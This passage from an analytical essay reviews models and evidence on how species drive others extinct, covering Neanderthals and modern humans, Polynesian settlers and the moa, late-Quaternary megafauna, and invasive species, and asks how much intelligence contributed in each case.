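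Some researchers therefore think that growing populations of modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes how many small waves of immigration into Neanderthal communities could have done this, each diluting the local genes a little further. The model assumes an unlimited supply of immigrants because modern humans were far more numerous. Currie and Meneganzin note that, on this view, it would be inaccurate to call Neanderthals truly extinct. They also point out that many species interbreed occasionally and still count as separate, and they doubt that absorption explains the disappearance across all of Eurasia.

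No Neanderthal population survives, so if Neanderthals were a separate species, they went extinct in the ordinary sense. But their extinction was less complete than that of the Guam flycatcher, which left no descendants.

### How a small advantage can decide the outcome

Competitive exclusion is the rule that two species with the same niche cannot coexist indefinitely, so the weaker competitor disappears. The standard mathematics is an extension of the logistic equation that described the Nile perch, and again comes from Lotka and Volterra:

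dN₁/dt = r₁ × N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + a × N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂ × N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + b × N₁) / K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the population sizes of the two species, r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates when both are rare, and K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities, the population of each that the land could support without the other. The new terms, a and b, measure how strongly each species holds back the other. If a is 0.8, an additional member of species 2 holds back species 1 by 0.8 times as much as an additional member of species 1 would. If the niches are identical, a and b are both 1.

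Suppose that the niches are identical, that K₁ is 102 and K₂ is 100, and that there are 50 of each species. The total is 100, so species 2 has stopped growing, but species 1 still has room for two more. As species 1 grows, the total passes 100 and species 2 starts to shrink, which makes room for more of species 1. This continues until there are 102 of species 1 and none of species 2. The growth rates affect how long this takes but not which species survives.

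If a and b are instead both 0.8, perhaps because the two species eat partly different food, the populations settle at about 61 and 51, and both survive indefinitely. The land also supports more animals in total, 112, because the two species together use more of its resources.

Comparing growth per generation shows how long exclusion takes. If one population grows 2 percent more than the other each generation, the ratio between them increases by a factor of about 7 after 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. Going from equal numbers to 10,000 to 1 takes about 465 generations, or roughly 11,600 years. Reaching that ratio in 6,000 years requires an advantage of just under 4 percent per generation.

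Researchers have applied this reasoning to Neanderthals since at least 1989, when Ezra Zubrow modelled how small differences in mortality could have led to their extinction. Flores, in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, uses a simple version of the competition equations with identical niches. Both populations have the same birth rate, which falls as their combined numbers rise, but the death rate is β for Neanderthals and the slightly lower s × β for modern humans. The ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans after t years is then

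(starting ratio) × exp(−β × (1 − s) × t)

Flores estimates the time to extinction as 1 / (β × (1 − s)), where β is the death rate and 1 − s is the proportional difference in mortality between the two groups. With a lifespan of 30 to 40 years and a replacement that took 5,000 to 10,000 years, this implies a difference in mortality of only 0.3 to 0.8 percent. That is probably too low, because the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans would have fallen only to 37 percent of its starting value by then. The difference would have to be about nine times as large, or roughly 3 to 7 percent, to go from equal numbers to one Neanderthal for every 10,000 modern humans in the same period. Even a gap of that size would be hard to detect from bones and stone tools.

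Even in a model with no competitor, a small drop in survival can be enough to drive Neanderthals extinct. Degioanni and colleagues (2019), in *Living on the edge*, found that lowering the survival of the youngest children by less than 1.5 percent led to extinction in under 2,000 years. With a reduction of 0.4 percent, extinction took 10,000 years. They also considered a new disease, caught from modern humans, that cut infant survival by 10 percent. If it had affected all Neanderthals, the population would have disappeared much faster than the archaeological record suggests.

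### Models in which chance is enough

Kolodny and Feldman asked whether modern humans needed any advantage. Their model has bands of hunter-gatherers in Africa and Europe. At each step, one random band dies out and a copy of another random band replaces it. Neither species is better at surviving or spreading, but a band of modern humans occasionally arrives in Europe from Africa.

If migration goes only into Europe, modern humans always replace the Neanderthals eventually. The number of modern humans there may rise and fall many times by chance, but new migrants can restart the population if it dies out, whereas Neanderthal extinction is permanent. The number of migrants affects only how long replacement takes.

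Kolodny and Feldman also modeled Neanderthals migrating into Africa. The odds still favored the species with the larger homeland, by roughly the square of the ratio of the two populations. When Africa held ten times as many bands as Europe, the two species had equal chances only if each Neanderthal band was about 100 times as likely as a modern human band to send out migrants.

The model also had to fit the length of the overlap, which Kolodny and Feldman took to be 12,000 years. For a European population of 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject pure chance only if a band's territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years.

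Shultz and colleagues replied that chance is too slow and too unreliable. They lined up 50 Neanderthal and 50 modern human bands on either side of a border. When a band at the border dies, the neighbouring bands compete for its place, and modern humans win with probability p. The chance that they end up with all the territory is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)⁵⁰)

If modern humans and Neanderthals are equally likely to win each contest, each is equally likely to replace the other. If modern humans win 51 percent of the contests, they replace the Neanderthals about 88 percent of the time, and if they win 52 percent, about 98 percent of the time. If a typical band lasted 20 years, replacement by chance alone would have taken at least 50,000 years.

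That estimate depends heavily on the model's layout, which lets territory pass between species only at a single border. In the main version of Kolodny and Feldman's model, any band can replace any other in the same region. Real groups were probably somewhere in between. The objection to one-way migration is stronger. If modern humans could establish themselves in Neanderthal territory but Neanderthals could not do the same in theirs, that may itself have been an advantage. Chance alone should also have carried some Neanderthals into Africa, but Shultz and colleagues know of no Neanderthal fossils or tools from there.

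Estimates of the Neanderthal population range from 5,000 to 70,000, divided into small, isolated groups. The parents of one Neanderthal woman from the Altai mountains were about as closely related as half-siblings. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) simulates Neanderthal populations with no modern humans present. The simulations cover up to 10,000 years and use the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers.

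Inbreeding alone threatened only populations that started with 50 people. Allee effects were much more dangerous, because people in a thinly spread population may struggle to find mates. The share of women who give birth in a year was

0.33 × N / (N + A)

where N is the size of the population and A is the strength of the Allee effect. Without an Allee effect, women have a child about every three years. In a population of 1,000, all ten simulations ended in extinction once A reached 301, which lengthened the gap between births to four years. At 200, with a gap of about 3.6 years, at least one of the ten died out.

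Four-year gaps between births are common among recent hunter-gatherers, so Vaesen and colleagues consider such an Allee effect plausible. But nobody has measured A for Neanderthals or modern humans. Some hunter-gatherers survive with gaps this long, presumably because fewer of them die young, so a four-year gap doesn't show that Neanderthals were close to extinction.

Small numbers alone also don't easily explain the timing, because Neanderthals had lived in small populations for hundreds of thousands of years but collapsed within a few thousand years of meeting modern humans. Vaesen and colleagues answer that a run of bad luck was bound to come eventually, and that modern humans may have hastened the collapse by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them from each other. This reasonably explains how small numbers made Neanderthals vulnerable, but it still gives modern humans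 a large part in the extinction, even if the two never competed for food.

Currie and Meneganzin argue that population size can't be a separate explanation from climate and competition. The explanation also has to include what kept Neanderthal numbers low and what allowed Africa to keep supplying migrants.

### What kind of advantage it may have been

*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adds culture to the competition equations. In the model, each species' population size and level of culture affect each other, and the two species can be equally intelligent. A small group of modern humans could displace a larger Neanderthal population if the modern humans' culture was sufficiently more advanced.

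According to Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction*, modern humans had to exceed a minimum number to displace Neanderthals, though a greater cultural advantage lowered that number. It fell further when Gilpin and colleagues added a feedback loop to their model, in which a cultural lead makes a population more competitive, which in turn increases the lead. The result supports Grace's argument that human power comes largely from accumulated culture. But the model assumes a cultural advantage, so it cannot show that modern humans had one.

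Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, simulated Neanderthals and modern humans moving across Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. The two populations competed for the same food and interbred a little, and Timmermann could switch each process on or off. Abrupt climate changes contributed to the extinction in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not cause it overall. The simulation matched the record only when modern humans were considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

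This implies a larger gap than the simpler models need, although the two kinds of model measure it in different units. The gap also provides little evidence about intelligence. The IBS Center for Climate Physics, which Timmermann directs, lists better hunting, stronger resistance to disease and higher fertility as possible sources of the advantage.

Genetic differences may also help explain why Neanderthals died out. Shultz and colleagues cite a simulation in which harmful mutations reduced Neanderthals' fitness, meaning their success in leaving descendants, to 63 percent of that of modern humans, or 39 percent under a different assumption about how the mutations act. This difference seems too large to apply directly to competition between the two. At 63 percent, modern humans would have gone from equal numbers to outnumbering Neanderthals 10,000 to 1 in about 20 generations, or 500 years,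 yet the two overlapped for thousands of years.

Specialists do not rate intelligence highly as a cause of Neanderthal extinction. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) surveyed researchers, who scored possible factors from 0 to 6. Population size had the highest average, 4.44, while social advantages of modern humans averaged 3.19 and cognitive advantages 2.19. These scores measure opinion. Currie and Meneganzin also note that "population size" is ambiguous, because every extinction is a fall in population size.

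Modern humans may have been somewhat more intelligent than Neanderthals, but none of these models requires it. Shultz and colleagues, who argue most firmly that modern humans had an advantage, say that Neanderthals could have been as sophisticated as modern humans, or more so, and still have been replaced by a population that left slightly more descendants.

### Overlap in needs and the gap in ability

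In the competition equations, whether a species survives depends on the size of its rival's advantage and on how much the two niches overlap. If each species affects the other a times as much as its own kind, the stronger one excludes the weaker only when

K₁ > K₂ / a

| Effect of each species on the other, compared with its own kind (a) | Carrying capacity needed to exclude a rival whose own is 100 |
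|---|---|
| 1 | Anything over 100 |
| 0.95 | More than 105 |
| 0.9 | More than 111 |
| 0.8 | More than 125 |
| 0.5 | More than 200 |

An advantage of 2 percent therefore drives the weaker species extinct only if a is above about 0.98. If each species affects the other half as much as it affects itself (a = 0.5), the weaker one survives unless its rival has more than twice its carrying capacity. Overlap can also change over time, as it would if AI systems took over more and more human work.

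Neanderthals and modern humans seem to have used similar niches. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) found this in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* by combining data from archaeological sites with simulations of past climates. Lack of habitat is a less likely explanation for the Neanderthals' decline, since *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* reports that the territory suitable for them stayed stable or grew while their numbers fell.

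Neanderthals and modern humans had similar but not identical niches, and nobody can calculate *a* from the archaeological record. Vaesen and colleagues also note that some recent hunter-gatherers avoid competing with their neighbours. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying capacity* also treats the supply of prey as important, since two competitors can share a region only if it provides enough for both. Neanderthals may have lasted for thousands of years in some places because the two species used different land or prey there, or because modern humans' advantage was small and took that long to have its full effect.

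In these equations, the overlap in two species' needs matters more than their difference in ability when that difference is small. A modest advantage is enough to eliminate a rival that needs almost exactly the same things, but a rival with other food or land to live on can survive a much larger advantage.

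## The first New Zealanders and the moa

Neanderthals and modern humans were close to evenly matched in intelligence, but the Polynesians who first settled New Zealand were far more intelligent than the moa they hunted. The moa were extinct within a century or two of settlement. This case fits the second-species argument better than any of the earlier ones, and it allows a closer look at what part the settlers' intelligence played in the extinction.

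Moa were wingless birds. Nine species lived in New Zealand, the smallest weighing about 12 kg and the largest about 250 kg. The islands had no native land mammals that grazed or browsed, so moa lived much as bison or giraffes do elsewhere. Live Science's *Giant Extinct Birds Grew Up Slow* reports that growth rings in moa leg bones imply the birds took nearly ten years to reach sexual maturity.

### How few people it took

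*New Zealand's moa were exterminated by an extremely low-density human population* (2014), a University of Otago press release, describes how Richard Holdaway, Chris Jacomb and colleagues dated the beginning and end of moa hunting. Their 93 radiocarbon dates on eggshell from early settlements showed that people began eating moa there after a volcanic eruption in about 1314. Another 270 dates, on moa remains from natural sites in the South Island, showed that moa vanished from the eastern lowlands 70 to 80 years after the first evidence of hunting, and from everywhere else about 20 years later. The last birds probably died within a decade of 1425.

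The team estimated that about 400 people founded the population and that fewer than 1,500 lived in New Zealand at the peak of moa hunting. That is roughly one person per 100 square kilometres, among the lowest densities on record for any pre-industrial society. When the moa died out, there were at most 2,500 people. These estimates come from a model of population growth and depend heavily on how long the extinction took. Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand's moa* adds that the extinction took at most five moa generations on the South Island, too few for the birds to evolve defences.

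Perry, Wheeler and colleagues (2014), in *A high-precision chronology for the rapid extinction of New Zealand moa*, found a longer overlap of about 200 years, with a likely range of 141 to 346. Most of the difference comes from the date of settlement. They dated it from the droppings of Pacific rats, which travelled with the settlers, and from seeds the rats had gnawed. They put people's arrival in the 1230s, though two imprecisely dated seeds may have made this estimate a few decades too early. Their date for the last moa, between about 1440 and 1445, is less than a generation later than Holdaway's. Both chronologies rest mainly on evidence from the South Island. Only four of Perry and colleagues' 111 dates come from the North Island, so the timing there is less certain.

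### Moa before people arrived

Some researchers had argued that volcanic eruptions or disease had already reduced the moa before anyone hunted them. Allentoft, Heller and colleagues tested this in *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization*, using DNA from 281 moa of four species. Most of these birds had lived in the 4,000 years before the extinction. A population that shrinks and stays small for long loses genetic diversity, but none of the four species had lost any. The researchers estimated that about 25,000 *Dinornis robustus*, the largest of the four, were alive when people arrived, and their numbers may still have been growing.

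All the samples came from within 10 km of each other, and the population estimate has a wide margin of error. The extinction also happened too fast to leave a trace in the genes, so a sudden population crash just before people arrived might not show up either. But there is no independent sign of such a crash, and the climate was fairly stable at the time.

Habitat loss is a weaker explanation than hunting. The settlers burned large areas of forest, but Perry and colleagues point out that plenty of suitable habitat remained when Europeans arrived, and that few moa species lived only in forest. Moa also disappeared quickly from the Dart valley, which nobody had cleared.

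### Why light hunting was enough

In the logistic equation that described the Nile perch, a population adds the most animals each year when it stands at half the number its habitat can support. The number it adds at that point is also the largest harvest it can sustain:

r × K / 4

Perry and colleagues estimated that there were about 58,000 moa at settlement, with a range of about 9,000 to 167,000. For their calculations, they used a starting population of 60,000, a population limit (K) of 120,000 and a growth rate (r) of about 0.005. The largest sustainable harvest was therefore 150 birds a year, or one moa in 400.

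Earlier estimates were that each person ate 2.6 to 5.2 moa a year, or one bird every 10 to 20 weeks. At those rates, the 400 founders in Holdaway's estimate would eat at least 1,040 moa a year, about seven times as many as the moa could replace.

Breeding speed makes a large difference to this result. Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, uses a growth rate of 14 percent a year for a plant-eating mammal of about 700 kg, the size of an extinct North American camel. With K still at 120,000 and each person eating 2.6 animals a year, the sums come out as follows:

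| Yearly growth rate when few | Largest sustainable harvest | People it could feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent (moa) | 150 | 58 |
| 1 percent | 300 | 115 |
| 2 percent | 600 | 231 |
| 14 percent (camel-sized mammal) | 4,200 | 1,615 |

The moa's growth rate is uncertain, but it has little effect on the conclusion. Perry and colleagues doubled the rate in their model, and separately doubled the number of moa. In both cases, 100 settlers who each ate about five birds a year, and whose numbers grew by 1 percent a year, still exterminated the moa within about 190 years. An earlier model by Holdaway and Jacomb produced a similar result. According to Archaeology Magazine's *No Moa*, it started with 158,000 moa and 100 people who ate no eggs and destroyed no habitat, and the moa died out within 160 years.

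The settlers ate moa eggs. DNA from bones in their rubbish heaps suggests that they also targeted nesting males, which may have been the scarcer sex in some species. Killing a nesting male could remove both a breeding bird and its egg from the population.

Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues simulated six moa species in *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence* and concluded that people probably took only 4 to 6 percent of the birds each year, along with 2.5 to 12 percent of the eggs. If hunters take 5 percent a year from a population that would otherwise grow by 0.5 percent a year, the population halves about every 15 years. At that rate, 60,000 birds fall to one in about 240 years. In the simulations, the moa survived only if people took no more than 1 percent of the birds a year and left at least half of New Zealand unhunted.

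The settlers could have wiped out the moa without intending to. They had no way to count birds across two large islands, and a harvest of one in 20 would not have seemed reckless. They may well have noticed the decline later, since moa were a rare luxury for several decades before they died out. But a hunter who spared a bird could not be sure that the next hunter would spare it too. The University of Adelaide's *Human settlement key to extinction of New Zealand's iconic moa* (2025) describes large no-hunting zones as extremely difficult to set up, given the settlers' social structures and their reliance on wild food. The settlers might have been intelligent enough to see the problem, but acting on it would have required scattered groups to cooperate, and many of them needed the meat.

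### Large mammals elsewhere

New Zealand was one of the last places to lose its largest animals. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more that lived in the last 129,000 years, of which only 11 survive. Researchers have argued for decades over whether people or the changing climate killed the rest.

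In 2001 the palaeobiologist John Alroy simulated human hunting to model the loss of large mammals from North America at the end of the last ice age. Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction* reports that the model correctly predicted the fate of 32 of 41 species, even with slow human population growth and little hunting. However, *Humans Hunted Mammals to Extinction in North America* (Gallessich, 2001) mentions more than 30 extinct mammals, and if most of them were among the 41, simply predicting that every species died out would have been nearly as accurate. Alroy thought the losses took place over about 1,000 years, too slowly for the hunters to realize what was happening before it was too late.

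Surovell's simulation starts with 100 settlers and 100,000 prey animals. The settlers grow to a maximum of 10,000, each killing 0.75 animals a year, and the prey dies out after 514 years. When Surovell varied the assumptions at random, 99.1 percent of 10,000 combinations ended in extinction. But he built the simulation to study how well archaeologists can date such an event. Because it assumes that hunting was the cause, it shows only that a small number of people could have caused the extinction.

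Some archaeologists object that North America has too little direct evidence of hunting, and that supporters of the hunting explanation claim their theory predicts this gap. In Surovell's runs with 30 dated animals and 30 dated archaeological sites, the two records overlapped only about 43 percent of the time, although people and prey had lived together for five centuries. A missing overlap is therefore weak evidence against hunting, but it isn't evidence for hunting either. Larger samples should help settle the matter.

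The case against climate as the main cause is stronger. Svenning and colleagues point out that earlier ice ages were at least as severe but didn't cause a similar loss of large animals. Elephants or their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years, surviving repeated climate swings until the most recent one. The extinctions also happened at different times on different continents, and they affected large animals far more than small ones or plants. Hunting explains that pattern more easily than cold or drought, because large animals breed slowly and provide more meat.

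*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* examined the genomes of 139 living species of large mammals. It found that 91 percent had declined, and that the declines had become widespread on every landmass between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago. It also found that the spread of modern humans explains this better than climate does. The dates fit the Americas poorly, however, because most of the extinctions there came much later, and Surovell's simulation has people arriving only 13,500 years ago. Either the genetic dates are imprecise or something else contributed to the declines.

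The two causes can also work together. *Climate Change, Humans, and the Extinction of the Woolly Mammoth* cites simulations in which hunters had to kill more than 2.7 percent of a healthy mammoth population each year to drive it extinct, but only 0.35 percent of one in poor condition. Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*, likewise conclude that a harsh climate created the conditions for the decline and that the spread of "culturally advanced modern humans" was crucial. Holdaway and Jacomb argue that the moa's extinction answers an old objection, that the continents had too few people to cause such losses. It does, but most large mammals bred faster than moa and had far more land to live on, so New Zealand alone can't prove that people caused the extinctions elsewhere.

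Africa and southern Asia lost fewer of their large animals than the other continents. People there were just as intelligent, so intelligence alone does not explain how much damage humans caused. Animals in Africa had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, which gave them time to become wary. Moa had evolved without people, and Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction* makes the same point about other large animals. Africa had also lost many of its large plant-eaters and predators long before modern humans spread around the world. If earlier human species caused some of those losses, Africa's most vulnerable animals may have died out sooner.

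### What intelligence contributed

The settlers' greatest advantage over other predators was their ability to reach New Zealand. The Polynesians built voyaging canoes and crossed the open ocean in them, whereas the brown tree snake had to be carried on human ships. The settlers also brought the Pacific rat, which preyed on small animals that people had little reason to hunt. New Zealand lost 30 bird species, three frog species and at least one reptile species before European settlement, and the rats probably contributed more than human skill to some of those losses.

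Once ashore, people could live almost anywhere. *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* projects that they spread across the South Island from the east coast to the west, which fits the early loss of moa from the eastern lowlands. Perry and colleagues found that moa disappeared from two sites about 550 km apart within a few decades of each other. *Ecological dynamics of moa extinctions reveal convergent refugia*, by Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues, concludes that the last populations probably lived in cold, mountainous country that was poor habitat for moa but hard for people to reach. These refuges protected the birds for only a few more decades.

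People could also switch between foods. They ate seals as well as moa, and the human population kept growing after the moa were gone, reaching about 100,000 by the mid-eighteenth century. When moa became too scarce to be worth a special trip, people still travelled through the same country for other resources and could kill any moa they met. Guam's snakes could also switch foods, living on lizards, so this advantage did not depend on intelligence. But people can use a much wider range of foods and habitats than a snake, and Boudry regards humans as the exception among predators.

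Tools and fire made hunting, butchering and cooking easier, but their effect on the moa's survival is less clear. Each person needed to kill only a small number of birds, and moa had no experience of human hunters. Even fairly inefficient hunters might have exceeded a limit of 150 birds a year.

### Individual cleverness and inherited culture

Most of these abilities came from culture accumulated over many generations. Wairau Bar, one of the earliest settlements, has more artefacts typical of early East Polynesian culture than any other site in the Pacific, according to *High-precision dating and ancient DNA profiling of moa*. The settlers arrived with a well-developed way of life. A few hundred equally clever people with no inherited knowledge of boats or navigation would have been like Grace's Stone Age genius, and would never have reached the islands.

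The timing supports this too. People had lived in Australia for tens of thousands of years before anyone settled New Zealand. As far as anyone knows, human brains did not change much in that time, but some of their descendants and relatives in the Pacific learned to build better boats and navigate thousands of kilometres of sea. Improvements in culture therefore explain much better than improvements in the brain why the moa died out in the fifteenth century and not 30,000 years earlier.

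Individual intelligence still mattered. The settlers came from tropical islands without moa, so the first hunters had to work out for themselves where the birds nested and how to catch them, in a colder country with unfamiliar plants and stone. Culture also can't accumulate unless individuals can learn from others and improve on what they learn. Nobody has measured how much intelligence and culture each contributed to the extinction, and it may not be possible to separate them, because every settler had grown up with both.

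## What the biological cases share and how much intelligence adds

In most of these cases, the species that caused the extinction was, as far as anyone can tell, no more intelligent than its victims, and sometimes it had no nervous system. New Zealand's settlers are an exception.

| Cause and victims | Intelligence of the cause compared with its victims | Mechanism | What sustained the cause as victims became rare | Time taken | Strength of the evidence |
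|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tree snake and Guam's birds | No sign of a large advantage | Predation | Lizards | About 40 years | Strong |
| Nile perch and Lake Victoria's cichlids | Similar | Predation and competition | Minnows, shrimp and young perch | About 30 years from release to collapse | Strong for a major role, weak for a sole cause |
| Rosy wolfsnail and *Partula* tree snails | Similar | Predation | Other snails | Often two years or less for one population | Very strong |
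| Chytrid fungus and amphibians | Far lower | Disease | Tolerant hosts and water | A few years at some sites, decades worldwide | Strong for the cause, weak for the number of species |
| Black rats' parasite and the Christmas Island rats | Far lower for the parasite, similar for the black rats | Disease | Black rats | Under ten years | Suggestive |
| Land plants and Devonian sea animals | Far lower | Loss of oxygen in the sea | Did not live on its victims | Hundreds of thousands of years | Moderate and disputed |
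| Cyanobacteria and other microbes | No nervous system on either side | Oxygen | Did not live on its victims | Up to 200 million years | Strong for the oxygen, weak for the extinctions |
| Modern humans and Neanderthals | Similar or somewhat higher | Competition, interbreeding and perhaps chance | Shared food supply and migrants from Africa | Thousands of years | Strong for the replacement, disputed for its cause |
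| Polynesian settlers and moa | Far higher | Hunting | Seals and other food | One to two centuries | Strong |

### Conditions that recur

Each cause was new to its victims or to the place where they lived. This is partly unavoidable, because a species that could not survive another it had long lived alongside would already be gone. Novelty is also far from enough on its own. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), written for the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, gives the example of the sea walnut, a comb jelly that eats the same tiny animals as anchovies. It contributed to the collapse of the Black Sea's anchovies but has not done the same in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea. Biologists don't understand well why an invader does so much more damage in one place than in another.

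Most of the recent victims lived on one island, in one lake or in a small patch of forest, so they had few places to escape to. Neanderthals had a much larger range and took thousands of years to disappear. The chytrid fungus killed frogs on several continents within decades, but people helped it spread there.

The predators and parasites all had something to live on besides the species they harmed. This condition comes closest to being essential, but a disease can do without it if it spreads just as fast when its hosts become scarce. The land plants, the cyanobacteria and the modern humans in Europe did not need it either, because they did not live on the species they may have displaced.

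Many of the species that caused extinctions also multiplied fast, as the Nile perch and the chytrid fungus did. But a small number of settlers exterminated the moa, so a species does not need to multiply fast if its victims breed too slowly to replace their losses.

An invented example shows why these four conditions seldom coincide and why islands are so dangerous for native species. Suppose each condition holds in one out of five encounters between species, independently of the others. All four then hold in one encounter out of 625. On a remote island, many native species have both a confined range and no experience of the newcomer. If those two conditions always hold there, all four hold in one encounter out of 25.

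### How often introduced species cause extinctions

Invasive species have contributed to 60 percent of recorded animal and plant extinctions, according to Roy and colleagues. They were the only known cause of 16 percent, and in the other 44 percent they acted alongside pressures such as hunting or habitat loss. The 60 percent figure is based on the IUCN Red List, which covers more than 150,000 species.

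In *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (2016), Doherty, Glen and colleagues linked introduced predatory mammals to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, 58 percent of modern extinctions in those groups. They thought the true number was probably higher. The count does not cover predatory snakes, fish or snails. Cats contributed to 63 of the extinctions, according to Scientific American's *The World's Worst Invasive Predators are Cats, Rats, Pigs and...Hedgehogs?*, and Deakin University puts the figure for introduced rodents as a group at 75.

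Most of these losses happened on islands. Roy and colleagues report that islands account for 90 percent of the extinctions in which invasive species were a main cause, but only 20 percent of all documented harm from such species. The Conversation reports that introduced predators threaten comparatively few species in the Americas, Europe, Africa and mainland Asia. Australia is a partial exception, because cats and foxes threaten large numbers of its birds and mammals, but it too is isolated by sea.

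Most introduced species are not deadly, despite the 60 percent figure. People have moved more than 37,000 species to places where they then established themselves, and Roy and colleagues found evidence of harm for just over 3,500 of them, or about 9 percent. At least 218 of the established species, or about 0.6 percent, have caused documented local extinctions.

The share of all introductions that lead to an extinction must be lower still, because the 37,000 do not include species that failed to establish themselves. But the count of 218 is too low by an unknown amount, because nobody monitors most native species closely and some invaders spread only after a long delay. For example, an assessment of Lake Victoria in the mid-1970s would have classed the Nile perch as harmless, like most introduced species.

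Even a low rate can produce many extinctions if there are enough introductions. If each established species has a chance p of causing a local extinction, the chance that at least one of n species does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each alien species has a 0.0059 probability of causing a local extinction, the rate that the IPBES figures imply, the chance that at least one does so is about 45 percent for 100 species and 95 percent for 500. Biologists currently record about 200 new alien species a year. If these resemble the earlier ones, about one of each year's 200 will eventually cause a local extinction.

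The rate for any particular pair of species is much lower. The 218 species caused 1,215 documented local extinctions, or between five and six each on average. If each of the 37,000 established species has met 100 native ones, there have been 3.7 million encounters, and about one in 3,000 ended in a documented local extinction.

The frequency claim is therefore partly right. Extinctions of this kind make up a large share of all recorded extinctions, too many to dismiss as freak events. But they very rarely happen when two species meet, and even more rarely on continents.

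### What the famous cases leave out

Biologists study the snake, the perch and the frog fungus closely because they did so much damage. Such cases can establish the necessity claim but not the frequency claim. They also don't show how often the killer is unintelligent. Four of the nine causes in the table have no nervous system, but anyone who tests whether intelligence is necessary will look for cases like these.

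Testing the recurring conditions properly requires comparing extinctions with similar encounters in which both species survived. Black rats allow a rough comparison. They have coexisted with another rat species in parts of the Marshall Islands, but Roy and colleagues name them as the only cause of the extinction of two rice rat species in the Galápagos. Black rats were presumably about equally intelligent in both archipelagos, so the different outcomes must be due to the native rats, the islands or luck.

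The famous cases also overrepresent predators. Predation accounts for 18 percent of the documented ways invasive species harm native ones, while changes to soil, water and other conditions account for 27 percent and competition for 24 percent. Many of these harms fall well short of extinction.

Gaps in the fossil record make extinctions look rarer than they were. Lemoine, Sayol and Faurby (2026), in *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands*, cite an estimate that about half of the bird species lost since the late Quaternary began (129,000 years ago, by their dating) have no known fossils. A predator or disease that wiped out only species with no known remains would not appear in any of these totals.

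### Brain size and survival in new places

Researchers can also use introductions to test whether intelligence helps. If it lets animals cope with unfamiliar food, enemies and surroundings, more intelligent species should establish themselves more often when people release them somewhere new. Nobody has given comparable intelligence tests to hundreds of species, so researchers mostly use relative brain size instead.

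Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, analysed 446 introductions of mammals, of which 343 (77 percent) produced a lasting population. Species succeeded more often if their brains were large for their weight compared with other mammals in the same order, such as the carnivores or the rodents. The estimated effect was 1.45, with a standard error of 0.64, and it rose to 1.94 when they allowed for the number of animals released and the variety of habitats each species uses.

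These estimates are changes in the log odds of success for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of relative brain size. If the logarithm is base 10, doubling a typical species' relative brain size would raise its chance of success from 77 to about 86 percent. If it is the natural logarithm, the chance would rise to about 93 percent. Either increase would be a useful advantage, but most introductions succeed without it.

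The result depends on correcting for body size. Absolute brain mass had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.84). Some neuroscientists reject relative brain size as a measure of intelligence. If they are right, there is little reason to treat the positive result as evidence about intelligence.

The evidence from birds is somewhat more direct. In 2000, Sol and a colleague found a similar pattern among birds introduced to New Zealand, and in 2005 a larger team including Sol confirmed it worldwide. According to Sol and colleagues' summary of this work, the successful birds also behaved more innovatively, which is closer to what people mean by intelligence than brain size is.

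Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, extended the test to 561 introductions of 72 reptile and amphibian species. The estimated effect of relative brain size on success was positive in six of the seven regions they compared, ranging from 0.28 in the region that includes Europe and northern Asia to 3.3 in sub-Saharan Africa. In Australasia it was −1.4, so species with relatively smaller brains did better there. Three of the six positive estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and two of those came from regions with only three failed introductions between them.

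A comparison of 16 reptile and amphibian families also favoured larger brains, and more clearly (p = 0.0022). But Amiel and colleagues point out that these animals have no brain structure directly analogous to the forebrain of birds and mammals. A larger brain might help them by improving their senses or movement without making them better at solving problems.

Not every group shows the pattern. The ecologist John Drake studied 39 introduced fish species and found no effect of brain size, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*. Parental care mattered instead. Fish that bear live young or guard their eggs established themselves more often than fish that leave their eggs unguarded, according to the University of Georgia's *Ecologist unlocks more of the mystery surrounding invasive species*.

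*Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no effect among parrots in the United States either (p = 0.341). The only significant factor was the time since people first introduced the species. Parrots as a group have large brains, so the differences in brain size between them may have been too small to matter.

Birds that reached oceanic islands without human help did not come from especially large-brained families, according to *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands*. The common colonists include small-brained pigeons and rails as well as large-brained crows and parrots. Island birds tend to have larger brains than their mainland relatives, but most of the difference seems to have evolved after their ancestors arrived.

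On balance, a large brain relative to body size probably helps a land vertebrate settle in a new place. But none of these studies measured what happened to the native species afterwards, and a newcomer that settles counts as a success in all of them even if it does no harm.

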